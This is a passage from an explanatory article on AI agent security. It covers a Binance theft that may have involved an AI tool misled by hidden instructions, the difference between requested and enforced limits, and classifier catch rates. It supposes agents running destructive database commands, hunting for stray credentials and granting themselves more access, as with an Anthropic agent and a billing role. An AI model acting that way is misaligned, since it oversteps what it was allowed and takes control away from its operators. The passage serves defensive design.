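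Muncaster doesn't explain how the attackers used the AI tool. They might have given it commands while posing as the engineer, hidden instructions in something it read, or exploited an ordinary software flaw. If the tool gave every authorised user a way into colleagues' computers, a remote administration program without AI but with the same access would have been just as dangerous. If the attackers tricked the model, its judgment was also at fault. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls, which is a reasonable precaution in either case.

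The trust that mattered in the Binance theft was built into the systems, which accepted the engineer's computer without establishing who was using it or why. In *사상 최대 8조4000억 무단 인출, AI 사용했을까*, a column on the theft, the Korean lawyer 이 (2026) likewise argues that a valid login doesn't guarantee that the work is legitimate. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone at Binance believed a wrong answer from the tool.

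Anyone who controlled the engineer's computer also inherited the deployment token. A token that expired within hours would have been harder to exploit, although attackers who still controlled the computer might have waited for a new one. A limited number of engineers had direct access to the wallets, according to a person quoted in *Binance*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. That restriction didn't help once the attackers controlled the right computers.

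### Enforced and requested limits

Lemkin's code freeze was a requested limit, which works only if the model follows it. Replit's read-only copy is an enforced limit, because software outside the model rejects any attempt to change the data. Approval prompts and Anthropic's classifier are enforced in that the agent must wait for a decision, but they protect the data only if the person or the classifier decides correctly.

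Suppose a company's agents propose 250 commands a year that would damage its live database. If staff caught 13.6% of them, as Anthropic's testers did, 216 would run. A classifier would let through about 28 if it did as well as in the August experiment, or about 43 if it missed 17%. If the agents could reach the database only through a read-only account, none of the 250 would succeed.

An enforced limit works only if the agent can't get around it. If the developer gives her agent a read-only account but leaves her own database password in a settings file, an agent that searches for other credentials may find it. If she is an administrator, the agent may be able to give itself more access, as Anthropic's agent might have done with the billing role. To prevent both, she would have to run the agent under an account that can't read the password or change permissions.

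Enforcing limits also makes an agent less convenient to use. Anthropic describes its sandbox, which isolates the agent's tools, as safe but high-maintenance, because users have to configure each new capability and some tasks need access that the sandbox blocks. A developer who finds it too restrictive may turn it off and end up with less protection than a looser limit would have given. It therefore makes sense to put the strictest limits on whatever is hard to restore, such as live data, and to let the agent edit code freely where version history can reverse its mistakes.

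Read-only access is probably enough for the empty contracts report. The agent can examine the database and suggest a repair, which the developer can test on a copy.
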